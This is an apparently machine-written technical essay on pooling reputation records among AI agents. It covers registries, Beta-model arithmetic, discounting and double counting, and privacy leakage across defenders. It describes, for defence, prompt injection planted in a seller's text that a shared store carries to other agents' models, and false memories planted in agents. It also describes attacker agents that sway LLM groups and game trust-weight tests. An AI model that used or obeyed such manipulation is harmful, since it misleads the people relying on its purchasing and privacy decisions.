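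Members' records can agree and still be wrong. If five members buy software with the same hidden flaw, all five may record a good outcome. Worse, a member may mark a dealing as bad because its colleagues distrust the subject, and those colleagues will then mistake their own opinion for new direct evidence.

The judgement field should therefore include the method the member used. Chishti and colleagues have fields for the method of checking and its strength, and they rank automated tests below an expert trying to find faults. They acknowledge that there is no standard vocabulary for such methods and no agreed way to measure their strength. A small group could start with three or four categories of its own, including "don't know yet".

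Members also need a way to correct a judgement, since a buyer may discover a flaw months after the purchase. ERC-8004 lets a reviewer revoke a rating, which marks it as withdrawn without deleting it. It also lets anyone attach a reply, so a seller could add proof of a refund. A private pool could copy both features, although somebody would have to show the seller the record before the seller could reply.

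### Giving every subject one name

The subject field needs a name that every member will use. An identifier tied to a cryptographic key is safer than a display name, which anyone can copy. The subject should have to prove at the start of each dealing that it holds the key, which also prevents an impostor from giving an honest seller a bad record.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* builds such an identifier from four parts: the family of blockchains, the particular chain, the address of the registry on that chain, and a number that the registry assigns in sequence. No two agents can have the same identifier, but one agent can have several by registering on more than one chain. Any links it declares between those registrations are unverified. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the scores of the same agents on different chains.

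An identifier can also stay the same while the agent behind it changes. The owner of an ERC-8004 registration can sell it along with its history, or replace the software it refers to. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* that an identity should therefore be tied to both the responsible user and the agent's code. The software fingerprint in the sample record ties it to the code. The fingerprint would not reveal every change, since the company that hosts the agent's language model can update the model while the agent's program stays the same.

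ERC-8004 has grown quickly, but *AgentValve* still described it as a proposed standard in October 2026. ASPERN's *rating changes*, a page on an analytics site, gave a live count of 2.36 million registrations across all Ethereum-compatible chains in late 2026, compared with about 170,000 on three chains in May. By ASPERN's count, ten addresses had written 34% of all ratings, and 92% of the rated agents had only one rater.

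Many of these identifiers don't lead to a working agent. In May, only 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. The part of the standard for independently checking agents' work had no confirmed deployment on the main networks by then. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) reports that one of two new draft standards covers how agents point to identities, skills and tasks on a blockchain.

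The registry's ratings also lost a safeguard before launch. In the first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent that accepted a task authorised its client to leave feedback. A later version kept a signed authorisation, but the contracts now in use do not check for one. *AgentValve* notes that more than 98% of ratings on the three chains contain neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. The authorisation also had a weakness, because a dishonest agent could have stopped customers from leaving feedback by refusing to sign.

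A closed group can use the registry for names and ignore its ratings. The group doesn't need a subject's permission to keep records, but if the subject signs something when it accepts a task, the member should save the signed record because the signature is good evidence that the dealing took place.

### Attacks through the shared store

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is supposed to read as text, and it may confuse the two. Suppose a seller adds a line to its product description telling any AI assistant to treat the seller as fully reliable. A member negotiates with the seller and saves the transcript, including that line. Months later, a second member's model retrieves the transcript while deciding whether to buy, and follows the instruction.

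Signatures don't protect against this attack, because an honest member has signed an accurate copy of the seller's text. Sharing also makes the attack easier, since without a pool the seller would have to show its text to each member separately.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats, including poisoned shared memory and prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent. The researchers scored 16 published security frameworks on how well each covers these threats. The frameworks averaged 1.34 on a three-point scale for data leakage, well below the researchers' minimum of 2. A generative AI model drew up the original list and a specialist then reviewed it, so the list is better evidence of which threats are possible than of which are common.

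An attacker may also get a member to record something that never happened. A seller could end a conversation by thanking the buyer's agent for three previous orders it never placed, and an agent that writes its own summaries might include them. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on AEP, cite earlier work on planting false memories in an agent using only ordinary queries. The simplest defence is to have conventional software fill in the dates, prices and payments from bank and courier data, so that the language model supplies only the judgement.

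The same software can limit what other members' models read. If the outcome field accepts only a fixed list of codes, an attacker can't put a sentence in it. Free text can stay in the transcript, and a member that needs to examine it can use a model that can't buy anything or write to the pool. That model may still be fooled, but it can do less damage.

### Protecting members' private data

The pool also contains the members' business secrets. Even a query can reveal one, since a member that asks about a supplier is probably thinking of buying from it. Members can avoid this by downloading all the records and searching them privately, but each member then holds a copy of every other member's records.

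Replacing the subject's name with a hash doesn't help much, because registry numbers run in sequence and anyone could hash them all to look for a match. Computing the hashes with a secret key stops outsiders from doing this, but any member still can. Members could also add random noise to the counts, but Chishti and colleagues point out that noise weakens the evidence, and the problem is worst for short histories. If a member has had two dealings with a subject and one went badly, enough noise to hide the bad one will also hide most of what the other members wanted to know.

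In AEP, the protocol with the numbered logs, the sender decides whether to share an item as it is, remove the sensitive parts before sharing it, or refuse. The recipient checks the item again before storing it. Wang and colleagues present this as a middle way between single requests and fully shared memory, in which all the agents use a common store. They rate shared memory as efficient and good for collaboration, but say it offers neither privacy nor protection against harmful input.

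That rating is the researchers' opinion. Their main experiments instead compared AEP with two other arrangements. In one, agents send requests to partners they already know, and in the other, they broadcast to every agent they can reach. The simulated networks had 4, 16 or 64 honest agents and two malicious ones. One malicious agent tried to steal private data, and the other tried to insert false information.

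| Arrangement | Private items leaked | Malicious insertions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 29–46% | 100% |
| Broadcast | 30–67% | 100% |
| AEP | 0% | 0–5.4% |

When the researchers removed AEP's safety checks, leakage rose to 35.6% and every insertion succeeded, so the checks account for nearly all of the protection. Controlling what goes out is also not enough by itself, since two existing protocols leaked nothing in the coding tasks but still accepted every malicious insertion. Each run had only six tasks, however, so a leakage rate of zero is weak evidence that a protocol prevents leaks. A network whose members all read from one store might do better or worse than the broadcast system.

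In another experiment, which bears more directly on the value of keeping records, malicious agents made up 40% of a network and returned plausible but corrupted answers. Under AEP, half of the agents' early contacts were with malicious agents, but by the end none were, and the task score fell by only 3.5%. With direct requests, the score fell to zero and the rate of contact with malicious agents never changed. Adding a model that screened individual messages did not change that rate either. The agents needed a history of who had sent bad material to be able to avoid those senders.

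Software can't decide every question about who should see a record. For the rest, members can learn from cybersecurity, where banks, hospitals and other organisations already exchange warnings through industry bodies, often called information sharing and analysis centres. Much of what they exchange is easy to act on. For example, each recipient can search its own machines for the hash of a malicious file, but a complaint about a cancelled tablet order is harder to verify.

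These bodies commonly mark their warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Red information is for the named recipients only. Amber information may go to people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know it, and a stricter amber label excludes the clients. Recipients may share green information within their wider community and clear information with anyone.

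A group of defenders could add such a label as an eighth field. The tablet record might be amber, its underlying transcript red, and a yearly count of cancelled orders green. The labels depend on recipients' good faith, because a member that has read a red transcript can still repeat it. They also need to carry over to anything derived from labelled material, or a model could turn a red transcript into an unlabelled summary.

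Some AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish reports on people who have used their models for fraud, hacking or propaganda. These reports describe methods and campaigns, which is useful to a human security team, but they do not provide signed records of individual dealings that another company's agents could add to their own. It is harder to find out what developers tell one another in private.

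## Combining members' reports with one's own experience

Suppose member A has bought from a seller four times, and three of the dealings went well. A wants to know how likely the next one is to go well. The raw rate is 75%, but raw rates are misleading for short histories. After a single good dealing, for example, the raw rate would be 100%.

The usual remedy is the *Beta model*. It assumes that the seller behaves well at some fixed rate, p, which A doesn't know. A starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A seller with rate p produces a good dealing with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p, so each good dealing multiplies the plausibility of that rate by p, and each bad one multiplies it by 1 − p. After s good and f bad dealings, the plausibility of p is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. Statisticians call this curve a Beta distribution, and its average has a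 simple formula:

estimate = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

A's estimate is therefore 4/6, or about 0.67. With no dealings it would be 0.5, because the formula works as if A had begun with two imaginary dealings, one good and one bad.

The width of the curve shows how much evidence supports the estimate. After A's four dealings, there is a 95% probability that the seller's true rate is between 0.28 and 0.95, a range too wide to tell A much. With 300 good dealings and 100 bad ones, the estimate would be 0.75 and the range would shrink to about 0.71 to 0.79.

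*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes a method, based on this model, for combining feedback from several agents. The method totals the good and bad dealings separately, then applies the same formula to the totals. Suppose member B reports 2 good dealings and 6 bad ones with A's seller, and member C reports 1 good and 3 bad. Together with A's own dealings, that makes 6 good and 10 bad, so A's estimate drops to 7/18, or 0.39. The 95% range narrows to between 0.18 and 0.62.

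| What A counts | Good | Bad | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own dealings only | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Both reports at full weight | 6 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Both reports at half weight | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Full weight, with B's report counted twice | 8 | 16 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

The reports changed A's view of the seller from probably behaving well to more often behaving badly. Whether 0.39 is too low for A to buy depends on how much A could lose.

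The counts can be fractions. Jøsang and Ismail let an agent record a partly satisfactory dealing as half good and half bad. This would suit a delivery that arrived late but intact. They also allow larger counts for more valuable dealings, so that many trivial sales have little effect on a seller's rating.

The imaginary dealings matter most when there are few real ones. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) shows that a few basic requirements determine how uncertainty should shrink as evidence grows, except for one constant, the number of imaginary dealings, which is 2 in the formula above. A can also choose how to divide these dealings between good and bad. If A knows that nine in ten sellers in this market behave well, it could start with 1.8 good and 0.2 bad. Its estimate from its own dealings would then rise from 0.67 to 0.80, but its estimate from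 all 16 would rise only from 0.39 to 0.43.

### Giving a report less weight

B and C may be careless or lying, so A may want to give their dealings less weight than its own. The simplest way to discount a report is to multiply both of its counts by the same fraction. At half weight, B's report becomes 1 good and 3 bad, and C's becomes 0.5 good and 1.5 bad. A's estimate is then 5.5/12, or 0.46. Each report keeps its ratio of three bad dealings to one good, but has less effect on the estimate.

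Jøsang and Ismail use a different rule, which starts by converting each pair of counts into three shares that add up to 1:

- belief = s / (s + f + 2)
- disbelief = f / (s + f + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (s + f + 2)

B's report of 2 good and 6 bad becomes a belief of 0.2 that the seller is sound, a disbelief of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.2. A rates B's reporting in the same way. If A has checked six of B's earlier reports and found four right and two wrong, its belief in B is 4/8, or 0.5.

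The rule multiplies B's belief and disbelief by A's belief in B, which gives 0.1 and 0.3, and assigns the remaining 0.6 to uncertainty. To turn the result back into counts, A doubles the belief and divides it by the uncertainty, then does the same with the disbelief. B's report now counts as a third of a good dealing and one bad one. With r right and w wrong reports in the reporter's history, the whole calculation is:

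- good dealings counted = 2rs / ((w + 2)(s + f + 2) + 2r)
- bad dealings counted = 2rf / ((w + 2)(s + f + 2) + 2r)

B's eight dealings now count as only 1.33, whereas scaling them by 0.5 would have left four. If C has the same reporting history as B, its four dealings count as one. A's estimate is then 0.55, compared with 0.46 under scaling, so whether A expects the seller to behave well more than half the time depends on the rule used.

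Škorić and colleagues object that the 2002 rule treats evidence inconsistently. The share of reported dealings that counts depends on how many dealings the report contains, so 17% of B's count but 25% of C's. The rule also limits the total that can count. With B's history of four right and two wrong reports, even 800 reported dealings would count as fewer than two.

The order of discounting and combining also matters. In an example from Škorić and colleagues, Bob tests the medicinal qualities of chocolate on Monday and again on Tuesday, and tells Alice his opinions. Alice's belief that chocolate is medicinal is 0.314 if she discounts each day's opinion before combining them, but 0.227 if she combines them first. For the same reason, B could raise its influence on A from the equivalent of 1.33 dealings to 3.2 by splitting one report of eight dealings into eight reports of one dealing each.

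Škorić and colleagues recommend scaling, which has none of these problems, but they leave open how to choose the fraction. A could use its belief in B, which is 0.5, or the Beta estimate of B's accuracy, which is 5/8. The choice matters most for a member whose reports nobody has checked yet. Belief in such a member is zero, so A would ignore its reports, while the Beta estimate is 0.5, so A would give them half weight.

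However, the ceiling limits the effect of very large false reports, which plain scaling does not. In *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation*, Teacy, Luck and colleagues describe a provider that invents a million successful dealings in a system with only 100 real ones, which pushes its estimated reliability to almost 1. Halving the million would still leave 500,000, which gives no protection. The 2002 rule would cut the million to two if the reporter had B's history. A liar could get round this by reporting the dealings one at a time, unless A merged them before discounting.

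It seems better to scale the counts and then explicitly limit the total that any one member can contribute about a subject. A limit of 20 dealings, for example, would leave B's and C's reports unchanged but reduce a million invented dealings to 20.

Whichever rule A uses, A should apply it to B's record as a reporter. Jøsang and Ismail discount by the reporter's general reputation, which would give extra weight to false accusations from a courier that delivers on time. Discounting also weakens a false report without correcting it. If the six bad dealings B reported never happened, A's estimate is still too low even when A gives the report half weight.

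### Counting a dealing twice

Adding counts gives the right answer only if each dealing is counted once. Suppose B tells C about its eight dealings, and C adds them to its own four. C then tells A that it knows of 3 good dealings and 9 bad ones. C's report is accurate, but A has already heard from B, so A counts B's eight dealings twice. A's total is then 8 good and 16 bad, which gives an estimate of 0.35 instead of 0.39.

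The error in the estimate is small here because B's and C's dealings were equally bad. The error in A's confidence is larger, because A counts 24 dealings when it has evidence from only 16, and the standard deviation falls from 0.11 to 0.09 without any new evidence. Relaying also undoes discounting. If A gives every report half weight, two copies of B's report together get full weight, and the estimate is 0.41 instead of 0.46.

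Members that exchange running totals can do much worse. Suppose A has had 3 good dealings and 1 bad one with the seller, and C has had 1 good and 3 bad. A sends its total to C, which adds it to its own and gets 4 of each. C sends that back to A, which now has 7 good and 5 bad. When A sends its new total to C, C gets 11 good and 9 bad. After three messages, C has a total of 20 dealings, though the two members have had only eight between them. They could continue until both were nearly certain about the seller without buying anything else from it.

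A total of 3 good and 9 bad dealings doesn't show who observed each one, so A can't remove any that were counted twice. If members pass on signed, numbered records, A can keep a list of the ones it has counted and skip any repeats. Members that don't want to send whole records can send totals instead, but only of their own dealings.

A can't find every overlap by comparing record numbers. If B and C shared the cost of one order, each may have recorded it separately, and A would need to compare order numbers or dates to notice.

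To count two dealings with a seller as separate pieces of evidence, the Beta model requires only that, once the seller's true rate is fixed, the outcome of one does not affect the chances for the other. Twelve separate purchases would normally meet this condition, but two copies of one purchase record never do. Škorić and colleagues give a stricter definition, calling two observations independent if knowing one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Taken literally, this would rule out any two dealings with the same seller, since a bad one is a reason to expect another.

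If A discounts reports by scaling them, it can safely use B's reporting history more than once, as Škorić and colleagues prove. For example, A can scale B's separate reports about January and February by 0.5 each time, because the history determines only the weight and isn't added to the counts. This reuse isn't safe under the 2002 rule, which mixes some of the reporter's history into the discounted counts. Users of that rule have to rearrange a network of reports so that each link appears only once, which sometimes requires discarding information.

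### Adding evidence or averaging opinions

Agent A could avoid some of this trouble by averaging the members' estimates instead of adding up their dealings. A's estimate is 0.67, B's is 0.30 and C's is 0.33, so the average is 0.43. The average gives C's four dealings as much influence as B's eight.

A more serious drawback is that averaging can't make A more confident than the members were. Suppose ten members have each had three good dealings with a seller and none bad. Each has an estimate of 0.8, so the average is also 0.8. Adding their dealings instead gives 30 good and none bad, for an estimate of 31/32, or 0.97. Pooling is worthwhile largely because of this gain. Teacy and colleagues favour reports of counts over bare estimates for the same reason.

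But if the ten members had all read the same three records, the right answer would be 0.8, and 0.97 would be far too high. Averaging is safer when members can't tell whose interactions the reports describe.

### Giving old records less weight

The Beta model assumes that an agent's behaviour never changes (ElSalamouny et al., 2009), so it gives an interaction from before a change of owner or software as much weight as one from last week.

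Jøsang and Ismail handle this with a *forgetting factor*, λ, between 0 and 1. A multiplies its existing counts by λ before adding each new dealing, so all dealings count equally if λ is 1 and only the latest counts if λ is 0.

One example is a subject with 25 good dealings followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the estimate after all 50 is 0.5, which is far too high given the recent failures. With a forgetting factor λ of 0.9, the estimate is 0.91 after the good dealings and falls below 0.5 after seven bad ones.

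Forgetting also discards good evidence about subjects that haven't changed. With λ at 0.9, no history can count for more than ten dealings, so a seller with a thousand perfect dealings has an estimate of at most 11/12, or 0.92. Kravari and Bassiliades (2014) observe in *DISARM* that a short memory can mislead, because a dishonest agent may behave well for a while and a reliable one may temporarily perform badly. Their system lets each agent decide how far back to look.

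The 2002 method judges the age of feedback by the order in which it arrives, which is a problem in a pool because members may report late. If C doesn't report a January dealing until June, the method treats it as the newest evidence and gives less weight to everything A recorded in between. Members' records carry dates, so A can use those instead, for example by halving a record's weight for every six months of its age, and then multiply the result by the weight it gives the reporter. If B's eight dealings are six months old and A gives reporters half weight, each of B's dealings counts for a quarter. C's recent dealings still count for half each, and A's estimate is exactly 0.5.

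### Subjects that treat members differently

All of these calculations assume that the seller has one rate of good behaviour for everyone. The seller described earlier cheated a small buyer twice but dealt fairly with four large buyers in all eight of their dealings. The Beta model gives the small buyer an estimate of 0.75 if it counts all ten dealings and 0.25 if it counts only its own two. Counting all ten equally ignores the seller's obvious pattern of treating large buyers better, but the small buyer loses the evidence from the other eight if it leaves them out.

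The pattern might also be an accident. If two of the seller's ten dealings went wrong at random, the chance that both would fall on the small buyer is 1/45, or about 2%. The chance that both would fall on the same member, whichever it was, is 1/9. The small buyer therefore has good reason to be suspicious, particularly if it had expected sellers to neglect small customers, but it doesn't have proof.

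A has weaker evidence that its own seller favours it. Three of A's four dealings were good, compared with three of B and C's combined 12. If the six good dealings had fallen at random among the 16, A would have had at least three of them about 12% of the time, so it should probably not conclude that it is a favoured customer.

A *hierarchical model* falls between full pooling and no pooling. It gives each member a separate rate with each subject and estimates how the members' rates are related. Teacy and colleagues designed one in 2012 called HABIT (Hierarchical And Bayesian Inferred Trust). Its lower level describes each source's opinions of the subjects, and its upper level describes how those opinions correlate with the experience of the agent using the model. The agent learns this correlation from subjects that both it and its sources have dealt with.

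Suppose the small buyer finds that ten other sellers typically served large buyers well 95% of the time but served it well only 60% of the time. When it hears that a new seller has been excellent to large buyers, it should expect good service about 60% of the time. In a much simplified version of the calculation, it could replace the usual two imaginary dealings with ten, six good and four bad. After its own two bad dealings with the new seller, its estimate would be 6/12, or 0.5. The more consistent the pattern across earlier sellers, the more imaginary dealings it could justify using. HABIT's calculation is more general and can also handle measures such as delivery times.

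HABIT doesn't assume a report means what it appears to mean, so it can use reports that discounting would discard. Teacy and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who consistently awards three stars to suppliers that the reader would give five. The reader can learn to adjust for this, and can even learn from a source that always reports the opposite of the truth by reversing its reports.

A gap between B's reports and A's experience could arise because the seller favours A, because B has stricter standards, or because B lies. HABIT can make good predictions without distinguishing these causes, but a group of defenders would still need to know the cause before deciding whether to expel B.

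In simulations, HABIT was up to twice as accurate as BLADE, an earlier model that also learns how to interpret each source but works only with fixed categories of outcome. Teacy and colleagues also tested HABIT on data from real web servers and report that its predictions were accurate.

Its greatest weakness for this purpose is that A must have dealt with several of the same subjects as B before A can learn anything about how their experiences are related. In a market as thin as the one in Anthropic's office, two members would have few trading partners in common, so the upper level would have little data to work with. The small buyer might do better to favour its own dealings and those of other small buyers.

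### How language models weigh one another's opinions

Ordinary software can do this arithmetic exactly, but an agent built on a language model may instead read its colleagues' reports and form an impression of the seller. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) studied how such agents influence one another in groups.

The researchers gave groups of four to eight agents 200 multiple-choice questions, half on common sense and half on choosing the right software tool for a job. Each agent first answered alone. The agents then exchanged messages for ten rounds, stating in each round how probable they thought each option was. In each group, the researchers gave one agent, the attacker, a wrong answer and told it to defend that answer. They ran the experiment with six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B.

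The researchers then fitted the agents' stated beliefs to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an equation that sociologists developed to describe how people in a group change their opinions:

new belief = γ × initial belief + (1 − γ) × α × current belief + (1 − γ) × (1 − α) × weighted average of neighbours' beliefs

Here γ is the agent's stubbornness, the weight it gives to what it believed before the discussion. It gives a share α of the remaining weight to its current belief and divides the rest among its neighbours, using weights that add up to 1. Suppose A has γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, and gives B and C equal weight. It starts with an estimate of 0.67 for the seller and hears 0.30 from B and 0.33 from C. After one round, its belief is 0.53.

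The equation fitted the models' behaviour well, accounting for between 85% and 98% of the variation in their beliefs, depending on the model and the set of questions. When the researchers fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, it accounted for between 77% and 97%. This test is easier than it sounds, because the groups usually settled down in under ten rounds. The equation describes what happened when the agents talked, and they did not calculate anything of the kind themselves.

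If agents judged sellers in the same way, they would make two of the mistakes described above. The equation averages opinions without accounting for the number of dealings behind each one, and it counts the same opinion again in every round. Suppose A has no stubbornness, keeps α at 0.5, and has one neighbour that insists the seller never behaves well. A's belief falls from 0.67 to 0.33 after one round, to 0.17 after two, and to below 0.01 after seven, even though the neighbour has offered no new evidence.

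Abedini and colleagues show that, in general, if all the other agents are willing to abandon their initial beliefs, one agent that never changes its mind will eventually convert everyone connected to it, even if they give it little weight. If the others are somewhat stubborn, it can't convert them completely. With γ at 0.2, A's belief in the example would settle at 0.22.

The experiments don't show that language models would treat counts of dealings this way. The agents were all answering the same question and had no private history to contribute, so averaging their opinions was not unreasonable. An agent that reads "2 good, 6 bad" might give it more weight than "0 good, 1 bad". Abedini and colleagues did not test this, but it is well worth testing.

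The researchers measured how often the attacker succeeded. They took the questions that a group answered correctly without an attacker, and counted how many of the other agents began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. In groups of six, the attacker's success rate averaged 65% when every message had to pass through the attacker, 33% when all the agents talked to one another directly, and 24% when an honest agent was at the centre and the attacker was one of the five around it. A group of defenders should therefore be wary of letting one member collect and summarise everybody's reports.

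Larger groups generally resisted better. Instructing honest agents to be more stubborn and persuasive usually helped too, although the smallest model, Ministral 3 14B, improved only modestly. But stubbornness makes it harder for a group to agree, and a stubborn A would be slow to accept a true warning from B.

The researchers preferred a defence that attached a trust weight to each agent's messages. The owner of the system set the weights by testing agents on questions with known answers, and told the agents to treat the weights as the main factor in their decisions. In the *warm-up* version, each agent answered ten test questions, and its weight was fixed at the square of its accuracy, so an agent that got 80% right had a weight of 0.64. In the *sparse* version, every agent started at 0.5, and the owner updated the weights using a random fifth of the questions during the main task. A third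 version combined the two.

The researchers also tried a more cunning attacker, which knew when the warm-up was taking place and answered those questions correctly. The table gives the attacker's success rate for the five models in this part of the study:

| Model | No defence | Warm-up | Sparse | Warm-up, cunning attacker | Combined, cunning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 35% | 78% | 36% |
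| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 5% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 16% | 46% | 17% |

The weights nearly always helped against the simple attacker. However, the sparse version made MiniMax-M2.5 more vulnerable, according to figures from Abedini and colleagues, who nevertheless describe the improvement as consistent across models.

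The cunning attacker exploited the fixed weights. GPT-OSS-120B, the hardest model to mislead without any defence, became the easiest, presumably because it obeyed the instruction to follow the agent with the highest weight. Continuing to update the weights undid much of the damage, but three of the five models were still more vulnerable to the cunning attacker than they had been to the simple attacker with no defence.

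A defender can avoid the effects of persuasion and repetition by keeping its language model out of the calculation. Conventional software can check the record numbers, apply the weights for age and reporting trust, and add up the counts. The model then receives only one estimate and its spread, not B's arguments. This doesn't protect A from a bad weight, since the software would apply an inflated one just as GPT-OSS-120B did.

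## Joining query histories to catch an attack spread over several defenders

Adding up good and bad dealings can't reveal misconduct that no member has noticed. Suppose a questioner asks one defender which names belong to certain customer numbers, a second what those customers bought, and a third what they claimed on their insurance. Each defender answers an ordinary question, records a good dealing, and so estimates a 0.67 probability that the questioner will behave well. Pooling their counts raises the estimate to 0.80.

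Meanwhile, the questioner has put the answers together:

| Defender | Answer |
|---|---|
| Customer accounts | Customer 5520 is called John |
| Sales | Customer 5520 bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit |
| Insurance | Customer 5520 has no diagnosed heart condition |

John seems to be checking himself for a heart problem that no doctor has diagnosed. He could have bought both items for his father, but even a wrong guess could harm him if it reached an employer or a life insurer. Apart from the customer number, the example comes from *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025), which calls the problem compositional privacy leakage.

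Stricter limits on each defender don't prevent an attack spread over several of them. Suppose two defenders each hold a random digit, 0 or 1, and a patient's test was positive if the digits match. One digit alone gives no information about the result, but the two together determine it. A rule that no defender may reveal anything about the result would therefore still allow each to reveal its digit. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) similarly shows that when agents pass work down a line, each can stay within its own limit while the whole system leaks far more. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey, calls this kind of leakage the "least addressed by per-step controls", meaning checks on one action at a time.

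To catch the questioner, someone has to look at the three questions together. Members therefore need to record what the questioner asked for and about whom, even when the interaction went well.

### A test with 119 scenarios

Patil and colleagues built 119 artificial scenarios in which several defenders hold separate tables. Each defender knows what kinds of data the others hold but not the entries themselves. The attacker can question the defenders but can't see inside them. It may also start with some background knowledge. No single table contains the sensitive fact, so the attacker can learn it only by combining answers.

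Combining answers is often useful, for example to find duplicate insurance claims, so each scenario also includes a harmless inference that the defenders should allow. A defence that refused everything would protect every secret but fail on every harmless inference.

The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan. In one scenario, the attacker, an agent called Alice, wants to know who took company-funded flights to Honolulu. Under the plan, Alice takes employee numbers from its own travel notes, then asks one agent for payment methods, a second for names and departments, and a third for approvals. With no effective defence, Alice learns that Jane Smith in marketing flew on a company voucher with Manager B's approval.

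Because the attacker receives the plan, it never fails for lack of a good strategy. The results therefore approximate the most this attacker could extract, but they don't measure how often an attacker would work out on its own which tables to combine.

The attacker always ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The defenders ran on Qwen3-32B, Google's Gemini-2.5-pro or OpenAI's GPT-5, all of which are now more than a year old. Patil and colleagues compared six defences:

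- **Plain reasoning:** the defender thinks step by step about the question, using only its own table.
- **Sensitive set:** it also knows which combination of data is sensitive.
- **Query history:** it also considers the questioner's earlier questions.
- **Theory of mind:** it also estimates what the questioner already knows and what it is trying to find out.
- **Self-voting:** one defender with the query history votes several times and refuses if any vote is to block.
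- **Collaborative Consensus Defense (CoDef):** the defenders pool their histories of questions and answers, and each votes on whether to answer, refuse or give a vague reply.

Qwen3-32B also judged whether the questioner had reached each inference. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the percentage of sensitive inferences that failed, which the researchers count as blocked. The second is the percentage of harmless inferences that succeeded. The third, the *balanced outcome*, is the average of the first two.

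| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 / 50.0 | 34.1 / 65.9 / 50.0 | 70.5 / 63.6 / 67.0 |
| Sensitive set | 35.8 / 76.4 / 56.1 | 33.7 / 67.3 / 50.5 | 75.9 / 64.4 / 70.1 |
| Query history | 29.8 / 64.4 / 47.1 | 39.1 / 73.9 / 56.5 | 92.1 / 64.0 / 78.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 / 73.0 | 96.6 / 52.9 / 74.7 | 94.2 / 61.6 / 77.9 |
| Self-voting | 97.1 / 57.4 / 78.7 | 92.7 / 61.0 / 76.9 | 81.1 / 65.6 / 73.3 |
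| CoDef | 86.5 / 70.2 / 78.4 | 89.9 / 69.7 / 79.8 | 88.0 / 66.3 / 77.2 |

With plain reasoning, the questioner succeeded in 68.9% of both the sensitive and the harmless tasks when the defenders ran on Qwen3-32B. The balanced outcome is exactly 50 because these defenders in effect made no distinction between the two. Nearly a third of the harmless tasks failed even though the defenders had no instructions to protect anything, so many of the sensitive tasks counted as "blocked" probably failed for the same ordinary reasons, such as a misunderstood question.

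Theory of mind stopped most of the sensitive inferences but also hindered harmless ones, especially with Gemini-2.5-pro. The Honolulu scenario suggests why. The defender with the payment records refused Alice's question, even though it was Alice's first question to another agent. Under CoDef, Alice got the payment methods, and the defenders refused the next two questions. This result is closer to what a joined history should achieve, because the payment methods were harmless until Alice tried to attach names to them.

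With CoDef, harmless tasks succeeded slightly more often than with plain reasoning on all three models, while at least 86% of the sensitive ones failed. Results were weaker on a stricter measure, which counts a scenario as a success only if the harmless inference goes through and the sensitive one fails. CoDef's success rate was 52.9% with Qwen3-32B, 61.8% with Gemini-2.5-pro and 57.8% with GPT-5. No defence scored above 61.8% on any model.

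### Whether sharing made the difference

The table gives only modest support for Patil and colleagues' view that CoDef's performance comes from collaboration. With Qwen3-32B, a single defender that voted repeatedly (self-voting) had a balanced outcome of 78.7, compared with 78.4 for CoDef. With GPT-5, the ordinary query history scored 78.0 and CoDef 77.2. CoDef came first only with Gemini-2.5-pro, where it led self-voting by 2.9 points.

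The figure of 78.7 seems to be a mistake, because the average of 97.1 and 57.4 is 77.3. Correcting it would put CoDef narrowly ahead on Qwen3-32B, but differences this small mean little. With 119 scenarios, chance alone could move a balanced outcome near 78 by about 5 points in either direction.

The defences may not have faced the same scenarios. No whole number of scenarios out of 119 comes to 97.1%. The self-voting percentages for Qwen3-32B would fit 68 scenarios, and the CoDef percentages would fit 104. If the researchers left out some scenarios, perhaps because runs failed, one defence could have had an easier set than the other.

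CoDef also has more voters and more information than the other defences, and its instructions are different. The instructions may matter most. The share of sensitive inferences that failed rose from 29.8% with the query history to 97.1% with self-voting, although Patil and colleagues list the same information for both. Unless they made an exception for self-voting, the repeated votes should have been almost identical, because they report running Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives the same reply to the same input.

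The jump is too large for repeated voting to explain. A likelier explanation is that the printed prompt for the query-history defence tells the defender to answer the question or ask another agent, and never mentions refusing. A defender that votes on whether to block has to consider refusing. GPT-5 may have needed less prompting to do so, since 92.1% of sensitive inferences failed when it had the query history.

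It is also unclear whether the other defences kept defenders' histories separate. By the study's formal definition, only CoDef pools them. But the CoDef prompt lists the questioner's query history separately from its past dealings with the deciding defender, which suggests that the query history covers questions to everyone. If the query-history, theory-of-mind and self-voting defenders received the same list, they already had the joined questions, and CoDef added only the other defenders' answers and votes.

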